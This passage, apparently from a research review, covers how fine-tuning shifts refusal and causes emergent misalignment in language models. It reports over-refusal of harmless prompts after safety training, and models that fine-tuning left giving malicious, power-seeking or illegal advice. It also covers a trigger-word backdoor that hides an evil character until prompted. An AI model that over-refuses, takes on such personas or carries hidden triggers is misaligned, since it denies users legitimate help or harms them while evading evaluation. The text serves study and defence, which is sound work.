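Plain imitation caused severe over-refusal even though 16,000 of the 20,000 training prompts were benign. But safety training can reduce harmful answers without causing much over-refusal. When Gemma learned from answers that included reasoning, its harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, fell from 72.1% to 7.9%, while its refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose. It still gave harmful answers to 38.6% of a tougher set of disguised requests. The same method left Llama refusing 42.8% of the harmless prompts, so the good result may not carry over to other models.

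Much less safety data can have a similar effect. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in sequence on Python code, German-language summaries and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. In one version, they mixed 500 safety examples into the data for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful prompt with a refusal, and 150 paired a suspicious-looking but harmless prompt with a helpful answer.

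Mistral originally gave harmful answers to 52.1% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. With the safety examples, this fell to 1.0%, but refusals on OR-Bench-hard, another set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Scores on code, summaries and science were about the same with or without the safety examples, so a developer who checked only those tasks would have missed the change.

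These figures allow a rough check of the one-score picture. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the change in a group's refusal rate shows how far its average score moved. This calculation is not from the paper, and it counts a harmful request as refused whenever the model gave no harmful answer. It puts the rise in Mistral's average score at about 2.4 on HarmBench, 1.5 on OR-Bench-hard and 1.1 on XSTest. All three averages rose, as expected if the groups share one score. The average for harmful requests rose most, so the training seems to have made the model better at telling the groups apart as well as more cautious in general.

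### Loss of refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Training unrelated to safety can weaken refusal. In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and helpful answers. On a test of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, the share of answers with the worst possible harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

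The damage was consistently greater in some categories, including malware and fraud. A single score could still produce this pattern if some categories start closer to the threshold. In the invented example, lowering every score by 1 would raise the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 2.3% in a category that averages 3, but from 15.9% to 50% in one that averages 1.

Newer models have the same problem. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado left out the safety examples, harmful answers rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama, averaged over all six orders of the three tasks. Order made a large difference in Llama, whose rate was 10.4% after training on science questions as the first task but averaged 47.7% when science questions came last. A dataset's effect therefore depends partly on earlier fine-tuning, so testing each dataset by itself could miss much of the damage.

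Llama also over-refused much less often, with refusals on OR-Bench-hard falling from 72.4% to 12.3%. Many users would welcome that change, but it came with a nearly sixfold increase in harmful answers. Both changes are roughly what we would expect from the last column of the worked example.

One likely reason for the downward shift is that every example in an ordinary dataset shows the model complying. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* that benign instructions tend to lie on one side of the refusal direction. If so, training only on such instructions does little to preserve the model's behavior on the other side.

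### How the direction moves during fine-tuning

*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two changes inside a model that can shift refusal. Harmful prompts may activate the original refusal directions less strongly, or the directions themselves may rotate. Researchers measure rotation by recomputing the refusal direction after training and taking its cosine similarity with the original.

Du and colleagues tracked this rotation in three chat models over 10 epochs of training on reasoning problems and general dialogue. The direction rotated in all three, most sharply in the first epoch, and always rotated strongly in the layers near the output. The success rate of harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past refusal, rose steeply during the same training.

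The team tested whether the movement caused the loss of refusal by penalizing any change in how far the activations on training examples extended along the original direction. The last column shows the results of applying a strong penalty early in training and then removing it.

| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with an early penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
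| LLaMA2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% |

The penalty also reduced the rotation. The models' reasoning scores were slightly higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, which is evidence that the penalty didn't protect refusal just by restraining training in general. Movement along the refusal direction therefore probably causes a large part of the damage, but apparently not all of it, since attack success remained well above its original level in every model.

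Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show that rotation alone predicts behavior poorly. They also tried a gentler version of the safety training, in which the model learned to match its original outputs on the 500 safety examples instead of the supplied answers. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Model and training | Cosine to original direction | HarmBench requests with harmful answers | OR-Bench-hard prompts refused |
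|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, tasks and safety answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, tasks and original outputs | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama, tasks and safety answers | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama, tasks and original outputs | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% |

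In Mistral, training on tasks alone and training with safety answers both rotated the direction by about 43 degrees, but harmful answers rose to 69.6% with tasks alone and fell to 1.0% with safety answers. The cosine between the old and new directions can therefore show that something about refusal has changed, but not whether the model refuses more or less often. A cosine close to 1 doesn't show that a model is safe either, since training Mistral to match its original outputs kept the direction almost unchanged but also kept most of the model's original tendency to answer harmful requests.

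The length of the direction is somewhat more informative. It measures the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In Mistral, it shrank by 28% after training on tasks alone and by 16% after training with safety answers. A smaller distance makes it harder to refuse harmful prompts without also refusing harmless ones. But the distance also shrank in the model that refused almost all harmful prompts, so it doesn't show which way behavior changed either.

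In the original Llama model, ablating the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals on a separate set of harmful prompts. After training with safety answers, ablating the model's new direction eliminated only 6%, so one direction at one layer no longer explained most of its refusals. The model may have learned to refuse in another way, or its scores may have been so far above the threshold that losing one contribution no longer stopped it from refusing.

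### One refusal direction or several?

Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can have many refusal directions. They describe these directions as a cone, the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal, though this control became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew.

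They also found that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. When they removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions from a small Gemma model, the other also became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute their activations from earlier ones. Explanations of side effects based on cosine similarity can therefore miss some, since a cosine of 0 at one layer doesn't rule out an effect at later layers. They still found several refusal directions under a stricter test, which requires that removing either direction leave the other unchanged at every layer. Removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, so they probably capture partly separate mechanisms.

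Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. When the model was steered, the choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for clarification, rather than how often.

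Ablating (removing) the safety direction had a less uniform effect. It nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Both results make sense if several signals feed into one decision about whether to refuse. Strengthening any one of them enough can change the decision, but removing one leaves the others in place.

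The existence of several refusal directions is largely compatible with the idea that refusals share a common cause. Many refusals must depend on the same variable, but that variable could equally be a line or a five-dimensional subspace, provided training moves much of the subspace together. Having several directions does make side effects harder to predict. A developer could estimate the change in over-refusal from a single shift if there were only one direction, but with several, the developer needs to know which ones moved and how they interact in later layers.

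### Harmfulness as a separate variable

Models may recognize that a request is harmful separately from deciding to refuse it. In 2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens, cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, which suggests that at least some over-refusal doesn't come from mistaking harmless requests for harmful ones.

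To test this causally, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along a harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness result is more convincing because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might produce it whether or not the model represents the request as harmful.

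Later work supports the separation in some models but not all. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's judgments. An apparent effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct disappeared in a stricter comparison with a random direction of the same strength. In one of the four models studied, refusal seemed to depend on broad moral content rather than specifically on harm. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, likewise conclude from six small models that early layers recognize harm and late layers determine whether the model complies.

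*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions differ more between categories than refusal directions do, and suggests this as a reason why fine-tuning on one category spreads to others. If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a developer could try to correct the model's judgment about one category, or strengthen the link between that judgment and refusal, without making the model more inclined to refuse in general. In the worked example, this would widen the gap between harmful and harmless scores instead of raising both.

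*HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method of this kind, which couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports that it improves safety without reducing general abilities. Training on answers with reasoning may work in a similar way, since the model has to judge the request before deciding how to respond. Nguyen and colleagues found that training with reasoning produced refusal directions unlike those from the other two methods in all three models. But only Gemma gave far fewer harmful answers with almost no increase in over-refusal, so a separate harmfulness variable seems to make a precise correction possible but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

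Refusal may also depend on the kind of character the model is representing. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines between the refusal direction and a persona direction of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while comparisons with a random direction stayed below 0.05 in size. Training that strengthens that persona should therefore weaken refusal somewhat. But a change of persona can evidently do much more than weaken refusal, since the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests while giving malicious replies to harmless ones.

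## How can a persona carry one lesson to every topic?

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of speakers, including doctors, novelists, forum trolls and fictional villains. Representing what kind of person is speaking helps a model predict the next word, because someone who lies about money will often lie about medicine too. If fine-tuning rewards bad medical advice, the model can fit the new data by shifting toward a speaker who gives bad advice, and that speaker may behave badly on every other topic.

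### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a detailed version of this idea, which it credits to many earlier writers. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a wide range of characters. Later training selects and refines one called the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly interact with it.

The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats training as an update of probabilities. A pretrained model has a distribution over personas, which includes many possibilities for what the Assistant is like. Each training example pairs a prompt *x* with an answer *y*. Personas that would probably give that answer gain weight, and the others lose it. This is Bayes' rule:

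$$p(\text{persona} \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{persona}) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{persona})$$

Suppose the Assistant could be competent and honest, careless, or malicious. When asked for ordinary code, the honest character adds a security hole 1% of the time, the careless one 30%, and the malicious one 90%. The table starts with an invented probability for each character and shows how insecure answers would change it.

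| Insecure answers in training | Honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 71.7% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 49.8% | 44.8% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

After five examples, all about code, the malicious character has most of the probability, and it would also answer questions about marriage. The same arithmetic explains why the educational version of the insecure-code dataset did much less damage to GPT-4o. In that version, the user asks for vulnerable code, which all three characters would supply about equally often, so the examples barely change their probabilities.

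Fine-tuning probably isn't literally Bayesian updating over characters. If it were, six thousand examples should leave almost no weight on an honest Assistant, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. The low rate doesn't refute the idea, because a malicious character might hide its malice most of the time, but Marks and colleagues also doubt that Bayesian updating fully describes fine-tuning. They also don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, or that understanding it would explain everything a model does.

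The persona explanation also applies to changes unrelated to malice. One model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance giving the number of US states as 38. People who use those names are more likely to be writing in that century.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *the persona selection model* could have explained the result just as well if the model trained on insecure code had stayed benign, since most people who write insecure code mean well and don't know better. A co-author replied that the dataset's examples look egregious, with vulnerabilities inserted for no apparent reason, and that the relevant question is whether malice became more common than in the original model.

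Both sides have a point. In the worked example, malicious coders start out ten times rarer than careless ones but overtake them because they produce such answers three times as often. If careless coders produced them just as often, the probability of the malicious character would never rise above about 9%. Which case applies depends on frequencies in the pretraining text, which neither side measured. The insecure-code result is therefore weaker support for the persona account than it first appears. The bird-name result, as the critic admitted, is harder to explain without a persona.

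### How the toxic persona was found

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for the features behind emergent misalignment without choosing a persona in advance. They trained their sparse autoencoder on the base model because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining. They then fine-tuned copies of the chat model on insecure code or on obviously wrong advice in one of eight fields, and measured the change in each latent's average activation on 44 test questions. Each latent's number is its rank by this increase, averaged over the nine misaligned models.

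To find out which latents cause misalignment, the team steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and looked for the greatest steering strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then read the documents that most activated the ten latents that stood out.

Latent #10, the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest effect. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%, close to the 60% from training on obviously wrong health advice. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment both in models fine-tuned on insecure code and in those fine-tuned on bad advice.

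In pretraining text, this latent responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, and especially to those that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. A randomly chosen jailbreak of that kind produced a higher peak activation than an ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and a higher one than another sort of jailbreak 93% of the time. GPT-4o wrote like a comically evil character when steered with the latent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latent represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait, although a feature for toxic speech in general might respond to much of the same text.

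Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The three most clearly sarcastic ones have cosine similarities of 0.02 to 0.20 with latent #10, so the sarcasm latents are not just copies of it. A model that learns to give terrible advice could be shifting toward someone malicious, someone joking, or a mixture of the two.

Adding latent #10 to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made it better at predicting the answers in every incorrect-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in almost every correct-advice dataset. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore lower the loss just by making this latent more active, a change that isn't specific to health or cars.

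But the toxic persona reproduces only some of the effects of training a model on bad advice. The table gives percentage scores from Wang and colleagues' wider set of tests. The original model scored 0 on all five.

| Behavior | Steered with toxic persona (#10) | Steered with sarcasm/satire (#31) | Trained on obviously wrong health advice | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 57 | 38 | 60 | 20 |
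| Power-seeking | 68 | 78 | 67 | 33 |
| Recommending illegal acts | 54 | 43 | 96 | 14 |
| Inventing facts | 16 | 81 | 100 | 68 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 22 | 84 | 12 |

The health-advice model got facts wrong in 84% of cases, but steering with the toxic persona caused no factual errors. None of the ten latents matched the full set of behaviors of any fine-tuned model. If one character is responsible, the model must represent it with several latents. Training may instead have strengthened several characters, or one character and a separate habit of giving wrong answers.

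### Evidence that the persona came first

The persona account requires the villain persona to exist before fine-tuning. Narrow fine-tuning affects a model without safety training at least as strongly as one with it, so the main cause can't be the removal of safety training, as in cases of lost refusal. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score was 7% before fine-tuning, from a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to people who asked for help with their lives. Bad health advice raised the score to 61%, compared with 62% for the safety-trained model, and insecure code raised it to 32%, compared with 19%.

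Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for insecure code or for inaccurate health, legal or car advice. Training failed in the health run. In the other runs the model learned to earn the reward, and in many cases it became broadly misaligned. Because a score carries far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The original o3-mini often mentioned in its written reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training, the reasoning in a small share of cases named a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

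*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It extracted directions for character traits at successive stages of pretraining, and directions from early stages still steered the finished chat model. Later training had apparently kept them instead of building new ones.

This evidence has a bias, though. As Marks and colleagues point out, features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that later training creates, so researchers would tend to find the surviving ones. Wang and colleagues' method increases this bias, because an SAE trained only on the base model has no latents for anything fine-tuning adds. The experiments show that pretraining features can account for much of the misalignment, but could easily have missed a new feature that also contributes.

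### The persona that fades

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. Many of these latents that could restore good behavior relate to answering questions or giving advice.

Adding back latent #-1, whose activation had fallen the most, had the strongest effect, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. This latent responds to instructional web text. Its activation peaks at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active latent, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent. Training on a few hundred good examples can have a similar effect to adding the latent back.

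The toxic persona latent causes misalignment when added to the original model and reduces it when subtracted from a misaligned one. But many of the latents that best restored good behavior did little harm when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. OpenAI describes the toxic latents as drivers of misalignment and the helpful ones as protection against it. When the researchers pushed a model away from latent #-1, its answers became abstract and whimsical, which suggests that a model that loses its usual character doesn't become malicious by default.

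If so, fine-tuning that only weakens the assistant persona should make a model odd instead of malicious, and a test for malice would miss the change. The success of latent #-1 also doesn't prove that its decline helped cause the misalignment, because a strong enough push toward clear, practical advice might override a villainous character regardless of its cause.

### Tracing the features to web documents

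All these results come from OpenAI's models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and compared it with a copy trained on good answers in the same field, so that changes due to the topic alone would cancel out. They then steered the well-behaved copies with about 30 features per model, chosen because the features' descriptions sounded relevant.

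| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Twenty percent of the selected features caused misalignment. Random features from the same pool almost never did, so this isn't a general effect of steering. But the features that moved most during fine-tuning were no better at causing misalignment than those that moved less, and most of the features that moved had no apparent connection to alignment.

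The strongest features weren't always the best ones to remove, either. Subtracting the top feature did not correct Qwen or Gemma 2 across all three fields, although subtracting a different Gemma 2 feature, for megalomaniacal declarations, brought misalignment close to 1%. Steering can evidently produce misalignment through a different mechanism than fine-tuning did, so the 62% figure measures how much misalignment that feature can cause rather than how much of the fine-tuned model's behavior it explains. The assistant persona result had stronger support, because strengthening a Llama feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

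Vetter and colleagues then asked what sort of text these features come from. The models' pretraining data is secret, so they ranked one million web documents from an open collection by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top documents included descriptions of dark fictional characters, many from fan sites, and accounts of domination and coercion. Features related to sarcasm responded to tone rather than subject, activating on documents about very different topics.

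Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases but didn't produce a coherent villain. The researchers also turned human-written documents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping their content and tone. Misaligned answers never exceeded 4.6%, and at that level 32% of answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 with under 10% incoherence. Pairs based on random documents produced 4.0%, so both the villainous content and the way it was written mattered.

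Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role rather than teaching the model a new one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the same idea to design training. It builds a desired persona into the pretraining text, then relies on later training to attach it to the assistant, a step it calls persona binding. The idea would also explain why, in Betley and colleagues' experiment with base models, insecure code had a much larger effect when labels identified the assistant as its author. An answer full of bad advice in the assistant's own style gives the model information about the assistant, which a story about a villain does not.

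Wang and colleagues found something similar with code. Training GPT-4o on vulnerable functions written by real programmers barely activated the toxic persona and produced almost no misalignment as long as the model stayed coherent. This fits the view that such code mostly comes from careless people and so isn't evidence of malice. But in Vetter and colleagues' experiments, human-written text about actual villains also failed to produce misalignment, so chat models may just respond badly to training on human writing.

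The tracing is correlational, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. A document can strongly activate a feature without having helped create it, and the documents may not have been in these models' training data. To establish where a persona came from, researchers would have to add or remove such text during pretraining and then repeat the harmful fine-tuning.

### Character as a latent variable

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* separates two meanings of "persona". It uses "character" for a lasting disposition that a model acquires in training, and "persona" for the visible expression of that disposition in a particular conversation. A model can therefore have a bad character that rarely shows in conversation.

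The paper tests this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and cars while playing an assistant that was evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. They then fine-tuned the models on answers from one field, and the trait appeared in the other fields too. Training on evil answers left general knowledge scores almost unchanged, so a model's behavior can change across fields without the model becoming less capable. Training on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice, by contrast, lowered the scores.

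To show that a character can stay hidden, researchers trained models on 500 evil answers to prompts that began with a trigger word and 500 good answers to prompts without it. The models behaved normally until the trigger appeared. Prompts that matched the trait also brought it out. With such a prompt, the evil-trained Llama gave usable help with 76% of malicious requests, compared with 1% for the original model. The disposition carried over to requests the training hadn't covered, but it depended on the prompt, so a test without the right one would have missed it.

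Training on incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in either model here, which conflicts with other work. Similar training had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and Vetter and colleagues found misalignment rates of 23% to 27% in the same Llama model with different harmful data. Differences in grading probably explain part of the gap, since this paper counts only clear malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Smaller models may also need more obvious evidence of malice before they infer that the speaker is malicious.

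The comparison is also a weaker test than it looks, because an evil assistant wrote the training answers, so the main thing the examples had in common was the trait the researchers later measured. By contrast, the insecure-code result is surprising because the training data never states a motive. The paper describes its evidence about internal directions as correlational. It mainly adds the distinction between having a disposition and showing it.

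### Is a persona more than a direction?

Refusal is already an example of a direction that many behaviors depend on, and explaining it doesn't require a persona. A persona may also be a direction, or a combination of several, but the term adds a claim about which behaviors go together. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines latent personas as collections of correlated propensities, bundled because the traits occur together in pretraining text. If this is right, a developer could predict some side effects of fine-tuning by asking what else is usually true of people who write like the fine-tuning data. A developer who knew only that a direction exists would have to steer the model along it and see what changed.

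Some shared features don't look like a person. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compared good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each latent contributed to the bad ones. They did this for one model trained on inaccurate health information and another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent had the highest estimated contribution in both models, and steering a well-behaved model with it strongly increased both faults.

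That latent responds to emotionally charged political argument, and it makes a model's answers provocative and extreme. A malicious character who threatens people wouldn't obviously flatter them too, so "provocative style" describes this latent better than any character does. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the convergence surprising. It suggests that at least some side effects spread through tone, and we might not have predicted this one by asking what sort of person wrote the data.

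One way to tell the explanations apart is to check whose words change. If training alters the model's picture of the assistant, lines by the user or a story character should stay much the same, whereas a general shift along a direction should affect them all. The evidence so far is mixed. The labels in the base-model experiment made a large difference, as the persona account predicts. But in a test by Marks and colleagues, the assistant's preferences also affected the user's text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the unfinished message of a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it tends to avoid. The model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its pretrained counterpart typically gave the two results about equal odds.

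A cleaner test would use unrelated traits. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German, although this training had included no examples of German replies. A commenter on *the persona selection model* proposes going further, by teaching a model that one fictional assistant, John, likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and that another, Sam, likes the beach, basketball and Dutch painting. Researchers would then train the model only to say that it likes the beach. If it started to prefer football when trained on more text about John, and basketball when trained on more text about Sam, a fixed direction for beaches or for sport couldn't explain the difference, because only the invented characters link the beach to a particular sport.

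## Does the shared structure cause the spread?

A feature that becomes more active in a misaligned model may be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. To show that a shared structure causes narrow training to spread, researchers need to establish four things:

1. The structure exists before the narrow training.
2. Removing it prevents the spread.
3. Adding it to an untouched model produces the same behavior.
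4. Removing or adding random directions does neither.

The second point requires that the model still learn the narrow behavior, because an intervention that prevents all learning also prevents the spread.

### Finding the structure before training

Nadaf tested all four points on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, starting with the released version. The model first answered a question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation). It then processed the same answer twice more, each time under a different system prompt. One described the speaker as a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other as a cautious, helpful writer. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker.

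Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) at 24 layers, and kept the four directions that captured most of the difference in each field. These directions define a four-dimensional subspace for each field. The overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The overlap between pairs of fields averaged 0.513, which corresponds to angles of roughly 45 degrees, and no pair was below 0.479.

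A high overlap doesn't by itself show that personas are special, because the subspaces Nadaf extracted for style overlapped even more, at 0.801. But only about 18% of the shared persona subspace lay within the shared style subspace, so the model's representation of a reckless speaker is mostly distinct from style.

The extraction shows that the structure existed before the narrow training, but it doesn't show where the structure came from, because this model had already been trained as an assistant. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that a misalignment direction was already readable in a Qwen2.5 base model. There is also evidence that persona directions from early pretraining still steer finished chat models. Together, these results make it fairly secure to conclude that the structure predates narrow training, though mostly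 for personas that researchers thought to look for.

### Removing it during training

To remove a direction from an activation, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it. For an activation h and a direction u of length 1, this projection is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Projecting the direction u = (1, 0) out of h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Nadaf projected out up to four persona directions at each of three middle layers, on every token, while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice. Nadaf turned the projection off during testing, so the results depend only on what the weights had learned.

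After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers to general questions were misaligned. When the persona subspace was projected out during training, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. In a model trained on reckless sports advice, projecting out the persona subspace reduced misalignment from 25.9% to zero.

The persona subspace overlapped considerably with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, so the projection might have disturbed that character. But misalignment was still zero when Nadaf first removed the overlapping part from the subspace and projected out only the rest.

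The random control is limited because a random four-dimensional subspace holds less than 0.1% of a typical activation, whereas the persona subspace holds much more. The control shows that removing four arbitrary directions doesn't have the same effect as removing the persona subspace, but it doesn't rule out that removing another heavily used subspace would. Nadaf acknowledges this and did not test such a subspace.

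A more serious problem is that the projection also eliminated the behavior the training was meant to teach. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave reckless answers to 90.2% of the questions in the field it was trained on, and the model trained under the projection gave none. The projection may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice, in which case there was nothing to spread. Or the model may have learned to give bad advice, but in a way that worked only while the projection was on.

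Nadaf suggests that being a reckless financial adviser may be part of the broader disposition, in which case no intervention could remove one and keep the other. This is hard to judge because the same alignment rating determines both measured misalignment and measured success at giving bad advice, so anything that makes answers better in general will lower both.

### Can a model learn the narrow behavior without the spread?

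In a similar experiment, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code while projecting out a single misalignment direction. A judge rated the model's answers to general questions, and they measured the narrow skill separately by how often the model wrote insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% in the random control, so it kept most of the narrow skill.

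This avoids the main problem with Nadaf's test, but the result is small. With one training run and 800 answers per condition, the difference is about 13 misaligned answers instead of 35. The direction also came from models that had already become misaligned, so the experiment doesn't show that researchers could have identified it beforehand.

Casademunt and colleagues had already introduced the method in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning, in which researchers use interpretability tools to find unwanted directions and project them out during training. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

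The best evidence that the spread can be separated from the narrow behavior comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected 20 SAE latents by a two-way test. Steering the original model with each latent had to cause misalignment, and steering a misaligned model the opposite way had to reduce it. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on changes in these latents:

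$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_k \max\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2$$

Here L is the ordinary training loss, λ is the strength of the penalty, and z is a latent's activation in the model being trained or in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is zero unless training makes a latent more active than it was in the original model. For latents that become less active in misaligned models, the difference is reversed.

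Without the penalty, training on incorrect financial advice made 40% of answers to general prompts misaligned. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21%. A very strong one lowered it to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. When the team also froze the layers after the one with the penalty, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence barely rose. The model still gave incorrect financial advice when asked about money.

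Penalizing the same 20 latents, all found using financial advice, also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other narrow datasets, by 93% on average across six datasets. The models' success at the narrow task fell by only about 4%. Penalizing random latents, or the latents that had changed most, worked partly or not at all. The full procedure also worked in a smaller Llama model and a Qwen model.

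A model can therefore learn to give bad advice in one field without becoming malicious in general. This makes it less likely that Nadaf's projection prevented the spread only by preventing learning, but it doesn't rule that out, because penalizing 20 latents is a much milder intervention than deleting a whole subspace.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They found new latents in the same layer that could steer the model toward misalignment, and penalizing the old and new latents together kept misalignment lower. Misalignment evidently arose mainly through the original 20 latents at first, but with more training it could arise through others. In Nadaf's experiment, misalignment stayed near zero through a second pass, but the narrow behavior was missing too.

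### When pushing the persona away makes things worse

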